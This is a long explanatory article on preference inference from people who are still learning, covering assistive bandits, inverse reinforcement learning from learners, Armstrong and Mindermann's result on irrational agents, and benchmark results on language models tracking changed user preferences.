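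When the assistant went first, it usually passed through three stages. It began by choosing all the options about equally often, which gave the person a fair idea of each. Then it let the person choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, it played the option the person seemed to like best. The assistant learned this pattern of exploring, observing and exploiting through training. An assistant trained for a noisily optimal person skipped the first stage, since that person has nothing to learn from trying the options. In the diner example, the assistant would book both restaurants for a few weeks, let the diner choose for a few weeks, and then regularly book the one the diner seemed to prefer.

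### Chan's view in 2026

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, was fairly critical of it when he looked back in 2026. He still thinks the central idea is right, and he considers the main result to be that an assistant can go wrong even in the long run if it ignores the person's learning. The finding that a worse learner can be easier to help now seems obvious to him, and he thinks he included the information bound largely to show that the work was serious.

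Chan's main criticism is that the model may be too simple to be interesting. The project began in 2017 as a more general game, in which the person and the assistant could move through a changing environment. The group reduced it to bandits after a conference rejected the first version, and Chan thinks this removed much of what had made the problem interesting. The paper also did not show how to build a practical assistant. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated people whose learning rules they had written themselves, and nobody knows the rule that a real person follows. Chan thinks even a toy application with data from real people would have been more valuable than most of the theorems.

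He says that almost nobody in AI safety has built on the paper, for two reasons. Assistance games were hard to apply to large models, and by 2022 most developers were instead training models on human ratings, with no model of a person who acts alongside the assistant or is unsure of their own preferences. He also thinks the theory produced few useful ideas. The first reason is weaker now that Laidlaw and colleagues have applied assistance games to a large building task, but the person in their game already knows the goal.

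### What real people's choices reveal

Data on how people learn has since become much better, and it does not closely match any of the five simulated learners. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026), 258 people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards whose chances of a win drifted over time. People stayed with a deck after 93 per cent of wins but switched after only 39 per cent of losses, and nobody followed win-stay, lose-shift strictly.

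If wins and losses are equally common, these figures imply that a person who asks for the same deck again has just won only about 61 per cent of the time. Someone who strictly followed win-stay, lose-shift would have just won every time. A request to switch is stronger evidence, because the person has just lost about 85 per cent of the time. Staying after a loss is often sensible in this task, since one loss is weak evidence against a deck that pays most of the time, so people might switch more readily in other tasks. Still, an assistant that treated each request as a perfect report of the last reward would make many mistakes.

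Zid and colleagues found that a different kind of rule fitted people better. Most participants seemed to leave a deck when its value fell below some threshold, without comparing the two decks. Only 3 of the 258 clearly compared them. This may undermine the result on scheduled trials, which depends on people favouring whichever option has the best average. A diner who is content with both restaurants might ask to stay wherever they last ate. An assistant could still learn from this diner by counting how often they ask to leave each place, but it would need to know that the diner chooses this way.

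*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) reports an experiment in which 52 people had 30 plays on six slot machines. An assistant saw every payout but could only suggest a machine. People playing alone had an average regret of 23, where lower is better. The best assistant, an upper-confidence rule that explored less as the game went on, had a regret of 22 alone, and people who received its suggestions did better than either people or the assistant alone. A standard upper-confidence assistant had a regret only one point higher than the best assistant when playing alone, but people paired with it had a regret six points higher than people paired with the best one.

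People changed their choice to match a suggestion in only about one of the 30 plays, but the suggestions affected what they chose later. Playing alone, people took about 5.4 plays on average to choose a machine that the best assistant would have suggested, compared with fewer than 2 when they had its advice. The assistive bandit leaves out this kind of delayed influence, because the person in it learns only from rewards.

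Pandya and colleagues also found two styles of exploring. Twenty-one people tried everything early and then settled, while the other 31 kept spreading their choices throughout. Of the early explorers, 57 per cent got their best score with the best assistant. Only 16 per cent of the others did, and 39 per cent did best with a mostly greedy assistant that was much worse on its own. The researchers sorted people into the groups by hand after seeing the data, and a person's best score over a few short games depends partly on luck. The idea that different assistants suit people with different exploring styles is therefore promising but still needs testing.

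### Assistants that don't know the learning rule

An assistant that cannot assume a learning rule may be able to estimate one. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 people learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures, and trained a neural network to predict how their understanding of the arm would change. The assistant used these predictions to plan how to teach, for instance by exaggerating the arm's sideways drift at first so that people noticed it. In a study with 10 other people, participants steered significantly closer to the ideal when the assistant taught them than when they practised alone.

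The participants were learning how a machine moves, and the assistant knew the correct answer. If they were learning their own preferences, the assistant would have no such answer to teach. Tian and colleagues simulated that case but assumed the assistant knew the best goal, and the assistant learned to push people towards that goal early on.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) estimates what a learner believes about the options without knowing the exact rule the learner follows. The method needs only the learner's choices and the assumption that their average regret shrinks towards zero. That assumption excludes anyone who strictly follows win-stay, lose-shift, and perhaps many real people. The observer only watches, so it cannot arrange trials as an assistant could.

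Knowing a person's bias can help a machine learn what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that most of these biases, at the right strength, revealed more about what the person wanted than perfect rationality did. A driver who plans far ahead may take the same route whether or not they like speed, while one who looks only a short way ahead will pull out to overtake if they like speed. But an observer who wrongly assumed a biased person was noisily optimal could do worse than by not watching at all, as in the assistive bandit.

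Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, applied this idea to a simulated person who gives losses and small probabilities too much weight. Their assistant sees which kind of outcome occurred but not how much the person values it, as if it saw which dish arrived but not whether the diner enjoyed it. It estimates those values by reversing the effect of the bias. When the riskier option was better, average total reward rose from 82.0 to 84.1 with the assistant, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), while an unbiased player earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, the person earned 161.4 alone and 159.2 with the assistant, because the assistant had removed caution that was helping. The study also assumes that caution is a mistake. If a diner simply dislikes uncertain meals, correcting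 for that dislike would work against their preference.

### Which experiences to arrange

In the assistive bandit, each trial tells the person about exactly one option. Real experiences often combine several options, which makes them harder to learn from. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who consumes a bundle of goods, feels only the total enjoyment, and works out from past bundles how much each good contributed. A diner who always drinks the house wine with the fish cannot tell how much of their enjoyment came from the wine.

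They show that the consumer learns fastest when offered goods one at a time. When a provider cannot observe the consumer's tastes, bundles that repeat the most common combinations slow learning the most, and bundles that break up those combinations speed learning. An assistant planning trials for the diner should therefore vary both how often the diner has the fish and what comes with it.

A provider who knows a consumer's mistakes can also keep the consumer from learning. Suppose the diner overrates the wine by one point and underrates the fish by one point. A meal with one serving of each will on average be exactly as good as the diner expects, so it gives them no reason to change either opinion. The provider can sell that meal indefinitely without the diner discovering either mistake.

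## What goes wrong when early choices are taken for settled preferences?

A diner can misjudge a restaurant for years even if nobody arranges their meals to keep them from finding out. A numerical example shows how often this happens and what an observer of the diner's choices would conclude.

### The diner who gives up too soon

Suppose the diner knows that an evening at the familiar restaurant is worth 0.5 to them. An evening at the new restaurant is worth 1 if they enjoy the meal and 0 if they don't, and they would enjoy 70 per cent of meals there. The new restaurant is therefore better, with an average value of 0.7, but the diner does not know this. Their starting estimate for it is 0.5, as if they had already had one good meal and one bad meal there. Every evening they go to the restaurant with the higher estimate, and they choose the new one if the estimates tie.

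After g good meals and b bad ones, the diner's estimate for the new restaurant is (1 + g)/(2 + g + b). This stays at 0.5 or above until bad meals outnumber good ones, and then the diner switches to the familiar restaurant. They learn nothing about the new restaurant by eating at the familiar one, so their estimate never changes and they never go back.

Let x be the probability that bad meals ever outnumber good ones. The first meal is bad with probability 0.3, and the diner leaves at once. With probability 0.7 it is good, and the diner leaves only if the lead of good meals later falls by two, first back to level and then one below. Each of those two falls has the same probability x, so

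x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. Good meals are more common than bad ones, so the lead tends to grow and the diner may never fall behind, which rules out 1. The diner therefore abandons the better restaurant for good with probability 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Those who leave do so after two and a half meals on average, and 70 per cent of them leave after the first. Each then loses 0.2 an evening for ever.

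The same kind of trap arises with other numbers. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who arrive one after another, see how every earlier customer's choice turned out, and pick between two products. If each picks the product with the better average, they behave like a single greedy diner with a perfect memory, and there is some chance that they all choose the worse product. When the products are close in quality, this chance falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of early reviews, so a hundred times as many reviews cut it by a factor of about ten at most.

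*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies exactly when a greedy chooser fails in the long run. The failure comes from what the paper calls a decoy. In the diner's case, the decoy is a situation where they would enjoy only 30 per cent of meals at the new restaurant. The familiar restaurant would then be the better choice, but evenings there would be just as they are now, so the diner can never find out which situation they are in by eating only there. A greedy chooser can escape if the options are linked so that trying one reveals the value of the other, for example if their average payoffs add up to a known total.

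Suppose an observer sees where the diner eats but not whether they enjoyed it. The diner has one bad meal at the new restaurant and spends the next nine evenings at the familiar one. The observer starts with even odds and assumes the diner is noisily optimal, picking the restaurant they prefer 90 per cent of the time. Each visit to the familiar restaurant multiplies the odds in its favour by nine, and the single visit to the new one divides them by nine. After ten evenings, the observer's odds are about 43 million to one in favour of the wrong restaurant.

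An observer who knew how the diner learns would conclude far less. Suppose the diner would enjoy either 70 or 30 per cent of meals at the new restaurant. A diner who has left must have had exactly one more bad meal than good, which is 7/3 times as likely if the new restaurant is the worse one. The observer should be 70 per cent sure that it is worse, however many meals the diner had there before leaving. Another thousand evenings at the familiar restaurant should not change that figure, because the diner would spend them there in either case.

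### An assistant that counts requests

An observer's mistake does harm only when somebody acts on it. In the assistive bandit, Chan and colleagues pair a greedy person with an assistant that always grants the most frequent request, which works well for someone who already knows what they like. Like the diner, the greedy person chooses between one option of known value and one of unknown value. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person requests the known option and the assistant chooses it in the same round, both will do so forever, and that for some payoffs this happens with positive probability when the known option is the worse one.

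Suppose the diner's first meal at the new restaurant is bad. On the second evening the diner asks for the familiar one, so each restaurant has one request. If the assistant settles ties by granting the latest request, it books the familiar restaurant. The diner learns nothing there and keeps asking for it, so its lead in requests grows by one every evening.

The diner gets stuck about a third of the time with this assistant, compared with 43 per cent of the time alone. The small improvement comes from the assistant being slow to respond when requests change. A diner who asks for the familiar restaurant after three meals at the new one still gets the new one, because they have requested it three times and the familiar one only once. A good meal there may change their mind. But a diner whose first meal is bad doesn't get this second chance, and these diners make up most of the failures.

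The noisily optimal model allows for mistakes, but it treats them as separate slips that average out as choices accumulate. Chan and colleagues describe the errors of learners as "stateful and self-reinforcing". One bad meal produces all the diner's later requests, so a hundred of them provide no more evidence than the first. Assuming a noisier person only delays the wrong conclusion. If the assistant assumes that the diner picks their preferred restaurant 60 per cent of the time, each request multiplies the odds that they prefer the restaurant they asked for by 1.5, and a lead of 20 requests still makes those odds more than 3,000 to one. The assistant avoids the mistake only if it assumes that choices are completely random, in which case it can't learn anything from them.

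Random exploration by the diner does not help much either. Suppose the diner asks for the new restaurant one evening in twenty out of curiosity. Without an assistant, they would eventually have enough good meals there to change their mind. But an assistant that counts requests overrules these occasional ones as long as the familiar restaurant has more, so the diner never gets to try the new one. This may partly explain why the simulated epsilon-greedy learner, who explores in this way, lost the most from an assistant that assumed they already knew what they wanted.

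Banihashem and colleagues find that even without an assistant, moderate optimism about uncertain options, or moderate randomness in choosing between them, leaves some chance of permanent failure. That chance falls quickly as optimism increases, but removing it requires optimism to keep growing with the number of rounds. A small share of optimistic customers greatly reduces everyone's losses from failure, because the others can see what happened when the optimists tried the neglected product. The assistant's scheduled trials similarly give a single diner information about neglected options.

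### What five choices reveal

For each simulated learner, Chan and colleagues' scores show how far the wrong model distorts what the assistant concludes from five choices, before it acts on them. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the assistant gives to the true payoffs after seeing the choices. Before seeing any, it treats all payoffs as equally likely and scores 0, so a negative score means it would have done better to ignore the choices.

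| The learner | Correct model | Noisily optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Under the noisily optimal model, three of the five scores are negative. If the scores are natural logarithms, the worst, −0.30, means the assistant gave the true payoffs about a quarter less weight than it had at the start.

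Even the correct model scored barely above zero for the Thompson-sampling and upper-credible-limit learners. Their first five choices give almost no information about what they will end up liking, so the assistant should have stayed undecided. When the person really was noisily optimal, five choices gave a score of 1.55. An assistant that expects choices to be that informative will infer far too much from a learner's first experiments.

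### Any preference can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant cannot solve this problem by inferring both what a person wants and how they go wrong from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question.

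The diner who eats at the familiar restaurant every Friday may prefer it and choose well, may prefer the new one but have given up on it too soon, or may prefer the new one and always do the opposite of what they want. Watching a person in enough different situations mostly removes the ordinary ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, but the ambiguity between these explanations remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

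Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific practice of choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well does not work for inferring what people want from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A few extra lines of code can turn any record of behaviour into a complete but absurd account of it, for instance that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do and succeed every time. A believable account is longer because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay. Simplicity cannot even distinguish a believable account from its opposite, because if we reverse the reward function and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given, the behaviour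 stays the same and the description is hardly any longer.

The formal part of the argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account is very short. The claim that believable accounts are long is argued only informally, although the long history of failed attempts to define rationality supports it. The theorem also doesn't rule out knowing what another person wants, since people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

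In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better cards. These opposite wishes lead to the same action. Someone who could see how Alice estimated her chances would know which wish she had. An observer of the diner also needs to know how the choice came about.

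### Assumptions about learning that help

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds specific errors into its model of the person. It infers people's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their movements around a simple grid, and so rules out most of the strange planners in the theorem. The paper also warns that a model can predict behaviour well and still misidentify what a person values. For example, the observer who counted the diner's visits would correctly predict every future Friday but could still be wrong about what the diner values.

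The errors a system assumes people make also need to be close to the errors they really make. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small mistakes in the model of a person can cause large mistakes in the inferred reward function. Under an extra condition on the shape of the person's choice probabilities, mistakes in the reward grow only in proportion to mistakes in the model. In the paper's experiments with several biases, more accurate models of people consistently gave more accurate rewards.

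In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first make a weaker assumption, only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one, with a total loss of at most the person's own regret plus one. But they prove that no method can reliably recover how much better the best option is. Someone who always ends up drinking tea may like it slightly or enormously more than coffee.

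To recover those amounts, they assume instead that the person's estimates converge on the true values and that the person keeps choosing noisily, with a known β. They can then infer the size of the preference from how often the person makes each choice. If β is twice as high, the same frequency implies a preference half as large.

The greedy diner meets neither assumption. With probability 3/7, their estimate of the new restaurant stays too low and they lose 0.2 every evening forever. Anyone who relied on their latest choice would then recommend the worse restaurant. Both assumptions in effect say that the person will try enough things to find out what they like, but the shoppers in Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's experiment settled into steady choices before they had done so. Other methods use the way people learn as evidence in itself.

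### When the preference itself changes

Unlike the diner's taste, people's tastes change, so an early choice that was right at the time can go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice such changes. A computer program generated six months of conversations between an assistant and each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Occasionally, a life event changes some of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event without saying what they now prefer, although later conversations sometimes reflect the new preference.

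In one example, a restaurant owner likes to hear stories when she needs comforting. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. The day before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model has to choose the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which is the kind of story she used to like.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 questions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and the average was 26.3 per cent. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected by chance. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history. Average accuracy was 25.1 per cent on changed preferences and 27.9 per cent on unchanged ones. On average, the models chose the outdated preference in 29.2 per cent of their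 wrong answers, compared with 25 per cent if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models favoured the outdated answer only slightly, so most of their errors had other causes.

The researchers also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions in three versions. The figures are percentages of all answers.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra, correct | GPT-6 Astra, outdated | Gemini 4 Argon, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, outdated |
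|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 29.5 | 63.5 | 19.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 23.5 |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 24.5 | 69.0 | 17.0 |

With the full history, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated preference slightly more often than the current one. Gemini 4 Argon made half as many mistakes, but in more than half of them it chose the outdated preference. Trimming the history to the relevant conversations did not help either model, so finding the right passages was not the difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference helped both models, though GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong.

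The models did worse with search tools that picked out passages resembling the question. With one such tool, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1 to about 42 per cent on changed preferences, probably because a conversation about a fire looks nothing like a question about how to encourage someone. In two of the three sets of conversations, the models did worse when the new preference came up more often than the old one, so they were not simply counting mentions the way the observer counted the diner's visits.

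The correct answers depend on how the program changed a person's preferences after a life event, which is open to dispute. Li and colleagues therefore gave three people the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. A majority chose the program's answer in 52 of 60 cases. In the cases where all three chose it, Gemini 4 Argon was right 76 per cent of the time with the full history, and GPT-6 Astra 33 per cent.

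To decide how often events should change preferences, Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Counting one-point moves raises the figure to 70 per cent, though some of that is probably ordinary variation in how people fill in a scale. A single new experience is therefore weak evidence of a large change in preferences, and an assistant that discarded what it knew about a person after each one would often be wrong too.

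## What can be inferred from watching someone learn?

Suppose the diner's street has three restaurants, and the diner has eaten at the Italian one every Friday for two years. Those two years show at most that the diner prefers it, not by how much. The months before are more useful. The diner went to the Thai restaurant twice and never returned, but switched between the Italian and the Greek for half a year before dropping the Greek. If the diner was learning sensibly, the Greek restaurant was a close second and the Thai one was not.

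An assistant that treats such early choices as settled preferences can go badly wrong, but an observer who accounts for the learning can infer more from these choices than from the habit the person ends up with. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998 and asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

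Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that someone who always picks the best option does not reveal how much better it is than the others. Some learners don't reveal this either. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who tries options at random for a fixed number of rounds and then sticks with the one that has the best average. This learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, but they spend as long on a terrible option as on a mediocre one. A learner's choices can show how much worse an option is only if the learner gives up on worse options sooner.

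### Two successive policies

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) describe Bob, who watches Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob speaks no Japanese, so nobody can tell him the rules. Alice soon beats her grandfather, who is no expert. Could Bob work out the aim of the game by watching her improve, and then play better than either of them?

The method compares two successive policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It assumes that the learner gets from the first policy, π1, to the second, π2, in a particular way. The learner works out the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then carrying on with π1, including a small bonus for staying unpredictable. The learner then chooses by the noisily optimal formula:

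π2(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Taking logarithms turns the second policy into a record of those values:

(1/β) × ln π2(a | s) = Q(s, a) + a term that depends only on s

But Q combines the immediate reward r with everything that follows. To separate them, the observer uses the fact that Q has to be consistent from one step to the next. If s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π1 picks there, then

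Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of [Q(s′, a′) − (1/β) × ln π1(a′ | s′)]

The last term is the bonus for unpredictability. Replacing Q with the logarithm of π2 and solving for the reward gives

recovered reward = (1/β) × [ln π2(a | s) + γ × average of D(s′)]

Here D(s′) is the average of ln π1 − ln π2 over the actions that π1 takes in s′. It measures how much the learner's behaviour in s′ changed, and is zero if it stayed the same.

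The recovered reward differs from the true one because of the term that depends only on s. The difference adds an amount when the learner enters a state and subtracts it when the learner leaves. This adds the same total to every route, so the best policy is the same under both rewards. In a different environment, where the same actions lead to different states, optimising the recovered reward could produce the wrong behaviour.

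Choosing a restaurant one Friday doesn't change which restaurants are open the next, so D adds the same amount to each. The gap between two restaurants is then (1/β) × ln(ratio of their new probabilities). If β is 1 and the diner now chooses the Italian over the Greek 73 per cent of the time, the gap is one unit. The first policy matters only in tasks where an action affects what the learner can do later.

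In practice, the observer sees the learner's moves but not the probability of each move. Jacq and colleagues therefore fit a policy to the learner's behaviour at each stage, then look for one reward function that explains all the changes between stages. In their first test, a learner on a small grid made one improvement on random behaviour, and the observer knew both policies exactly. The learner scored 0.72 after that improvement, while an observer who trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible.

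In the second test, the observer saw only 1,000 moves per stage and assumed a β less than half the true value. Only the first learner in the table improved in the way the method assumes. The last learner mixed random behaviour with the best policy in random proportions.

| How the learner learned | Stages observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
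| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases, and in the Q-learning case the difference was within the noise. Jacq and colleagues also tested four simulated robots, scoring the observer on a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed score and 1 is its last. Observers scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots, though the researchers had stopped the learners early, which left room to beat them. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the observer scored −0.99. The researchers suspect that the hopper fell so often early in training that the observer mistook lying on the ground for the hopper's goal.

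The learner in this model always evaluates its own behaviour correctly. Alice knows she wants to win and is learning how. A diner who is still learning what they like would improve their choices according to a mistaken estimate of their tastes, so the formula would return that estimate.

### Small changes in habits

People who are learning often get worse before they get better. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore drop the assumption that each policy improves on the last. They describe the learner's habits by a list of numbers, and assume that the learner keeps shifting these numbers in the direction that would raise expected reward fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer knows, and θ holds the weights. Each change in the habits is then

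change = step size × G × θ

where G records how much of each feature the learner would gain by changing each habit slightly. The observer estimates the changes and G from the learner's behaviour, then chooses the θ that makes the two sides of the equation differ least over all the observed steps.

One of their examples is a driver learning a new circuit. Suppose that braking one notch later adds 2 units of speed and 1 unit of time off the track, while taking corners one notch tighter adds 1 unit of speed and 3 units of time off the track. With a step size of 0.1, the driver starts to brake half a notch later and leaves the corners alone. The observer then has two equations:

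0.1 × (2 × speed weight + 1 × off-track weight) = 0.5

0.1 × (1 × speed weight + 3 × off-track weight) = 0

The speed weight must be 3 and the off-track weight −1. The driver passed up a faster way through the corners, which shows how much they dislike leaving the track. If the observer doesn't know the step size, only the ratio between the weights is certain, because doubling the step size and halving both weights would explain the same change.

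Ramponi and colleagues tested their method on a grid with five kinds of area. It recovered the weights from a single learning step when they could estimate G accurately, and from several when their estimates were noisier. It also worked for learners who did not follow the gradient. Jacq's method failed on the learner who did follow it, and needed more steps than theirs for two of the others. Ramponi's method also found a good reward for the hopper, but the comparison with Jacq's method favoured it. Ramponi and colleagues supplied a few relevant features, such as how far the hopper had moved, while Jacq's method had to build a reward with a neural network.

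A later method, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), also uses only the learner's states and actions, but it assumes that the learner's step size is small and that the observer knows it, and nobody knows the step size of a person.

### When the observer knows the learning rule

Guo and colleagues study what they call the inverse bandit, in which an observer sees which option a learner picks in each round but never sees the payoffs. The observer knows the learner's rule, including its settings, and the value of the best option. Without knowing that value, the observer could still estimate the gaps in value between the best option and the others.

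One of the rules they study is successive elimination. The learner tries every remaining option in turn and drops one when its average falls behind the leader's by twice a certain margin. After n tries of each option, in a task of T rounds, a standard choice is

margin = √(2 × ln T / n)

The learner dropped the option when the difference between the averages reached twice the margin. The observer therefore estimates the gap as twice the margin at the time the learner last tried the option. Suppose the diner uses this rule to drop restaurants over 1,000 evenings, and enjoyment runs from 0 to 1. The estimated gap is about 0.74 if they drop a restaurant after 100 meals there, and about 0.37 if they drop it after 400.

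An upper-confidence learner never drops an option for good, but the same reasoning works. The observer finds the last time the learner picked the worse option before returning to the best one. At that point, average plus bonus must have been nearly equal for the two options, so the gap between their averages is about the difference between their bonuses. If the worse option had 30 tries by then and the best had 500, the bonuses in a task of 1,000 rounds are 0.68 and 0.17, and the gap is about 0.51.

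If the observer knows the rule but not how wide the learner sets the margins, all the estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor, but the observer can still say that one option is twice as far behind as another. Knowing only that the learner is efficient is not enough. Guo and colleagues showed that the error of a formula that uses just the number of tries, and would apply to any efficient learner, does not shrink however long the learner goes on.

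### How little a fast learner gives away

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on every method of this kind. Suppose each option pays either 1 or 0, with an average between 0.25 and 0.75. Take any learner and any option that is not the best, and let N be the number of times the learner tries it. For any way of estimating the option's value from the learner's choices, there are two versions of the problem such that, in at least one of them,

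expected error ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√E[N], 1)

where E[N] is the expected value of N. This holds even if the observer knows the learner's rule and the value of the best option. The reason is that an observer who saw every payoff would also need enough tries to tell the two versions apart, and the choices cannot contain more information than the payoffs behind them.

The limit is 1/48 (about 0.021) with 9 tries and 1/160 (about 0.006) with 100. These numbers are small because the proof makes assumptions that favor the observer. The last column of the table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) of someone who sees every payoff of an option that pays half the time and averages them.

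| Expected tries | Lower bound on error | Typical error when averaging the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The error in both columns shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes four times as many tries. The estimators for elimination and upper-confidence learners come close to this rate.

A fast learner leaves little evidence about the options they rejected. An efficient bandit player's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so watching one for a million rounds instead of a thousand roughly doubles the tries of each worse option and lowers the bound on the observer's error by only about 30 per cent. With two options, the observer's error is roughly proportional to √(gap / regret), where the gap is the difference in their average rewards, so the observer can halve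 the error only if the learner loses four times as much reward. An assistant that helps a diner settle quickly on a restaurant also collects less evidence about the others.

Simulations matched the theory. With two options, the squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the learner's regret. With four, the worst option was the hardest to estimate, because the learner tried it least. Guo and colleagues then applied the method to battery charging, where engineers search for the charging procedure that makes batteries last longest. An upper-confidence algorithm chose among 20 procedures, whose lifetimes came from real experiments and physical simulations. The observer estimated the lifetimes from the algorithm's choices, and the estimates improved as the search went on. The observer could reasonably know the learner's rule here, because engineers choose the search algorithm themselves.

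### What the learner believes

All three methods aim to infer the reward that the learner is really pursuing, but a person who is still learning acts on their beliefs about that reward, which can be wrong. The diner who left the new restaurant after one bad meal rates it at 0.33 and the familiar one at 0.5, so they believe the familiar one is better by 0.17, when in fact the new one is better by 0.2. The diner's belief predicts that they will ask for the familiar restaurant next Friday, but only the true values show that they should go to the new one.

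*Learning from a Bandit Learner* gives a method for recovering the beliefs. It covers learners who choose at random in a way that depends on their estimates, as Thompson sampling does. In the reference model, the learner has an estimate for each option and an uncertainty σ about that estimate, and chooses the option with probability

P(option) = Φ((estimate − κ) / σ)

Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the cumulative probabilities of a normal distribution, though other curves of this kind also work. The learner sets the threshold κ so that the probabilities add up to one. Reversing the curve gives

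estimate = σ × Φ⁻¹(P) + κ

Since κ is the same for every option, it cancels when the observer subtracts one estimate from another. The observer can work out each σ without seeing any payoffs if they know how uncertain the learner was at the start and how much the payoffs vary. In this model, uncertainty depends only on those two things and on how often the learner has tried the option.

Suppose σ starts at 1 and the variation in enjoyment is also 1. After 8 meals at the Italian restaurant and 3 at the Greek one, the diner's uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/2. If the diner now picks the Italian 84 per cent of the time, Φ⁻¹ of the choice probability is about 1 for the Italian and −1 for the Greek. The diner therefore believes the Italian is better by 1/3 + 1/2, or about 0.83.

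This works only while the diner is still wavering. If the observer takes 84 per cent for 84.1, the estimated gap changes by less than 0.01. But if the diner has nearly settled and chooses the Greek one time in 1,000, the estimated gap is about 2.6, and an observer who thought it was one time in 10,000 would get 3.1. The method therefore uses only rounds in which the learner picks something other than their eventual favourite and both options have a reasonable probability. Requiring a higher probability makes the estimates more reliable but leaves fewer rounds to use.

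The observer also has to estimate the learner's choice probabilities, which a single choice doesn't reveal. In the main experiment, the simulated learners kept their probabilities fixed for batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so that the observer could estimate them by counting choices. With 500 choices per batch and 95 per cent confidence, the paper's guarantee is only that all the estimates are within about 9 percentage points of the true probabilities. Larger batches give better estimates, but the learner then updates its beliefs less often.

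A second experiment gave the observer the exact probabilities for three other learning rules, including Thompson sampling. The error per usable round levelled off instead of growing, even though none of the rules matched the reference model exactly. The share of usable rounds rose while the learners were comparing options and then fell towards zero as they settled.

### What would have to hold for people

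The four methods have worked mainly on algorithms, whose learning rules the researchers chose. Psychologists do recover hidden values from human choices, but under easier conditions. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach. In the model, after each reward a person moves their value for the chosen option part of the way towards that reward, lets the other values fade, and then chooses with some randomness. The researcher looks for the learning speed and sensitivity to reward that make the person's choices most likely, then uses them to calculate the values at every step.

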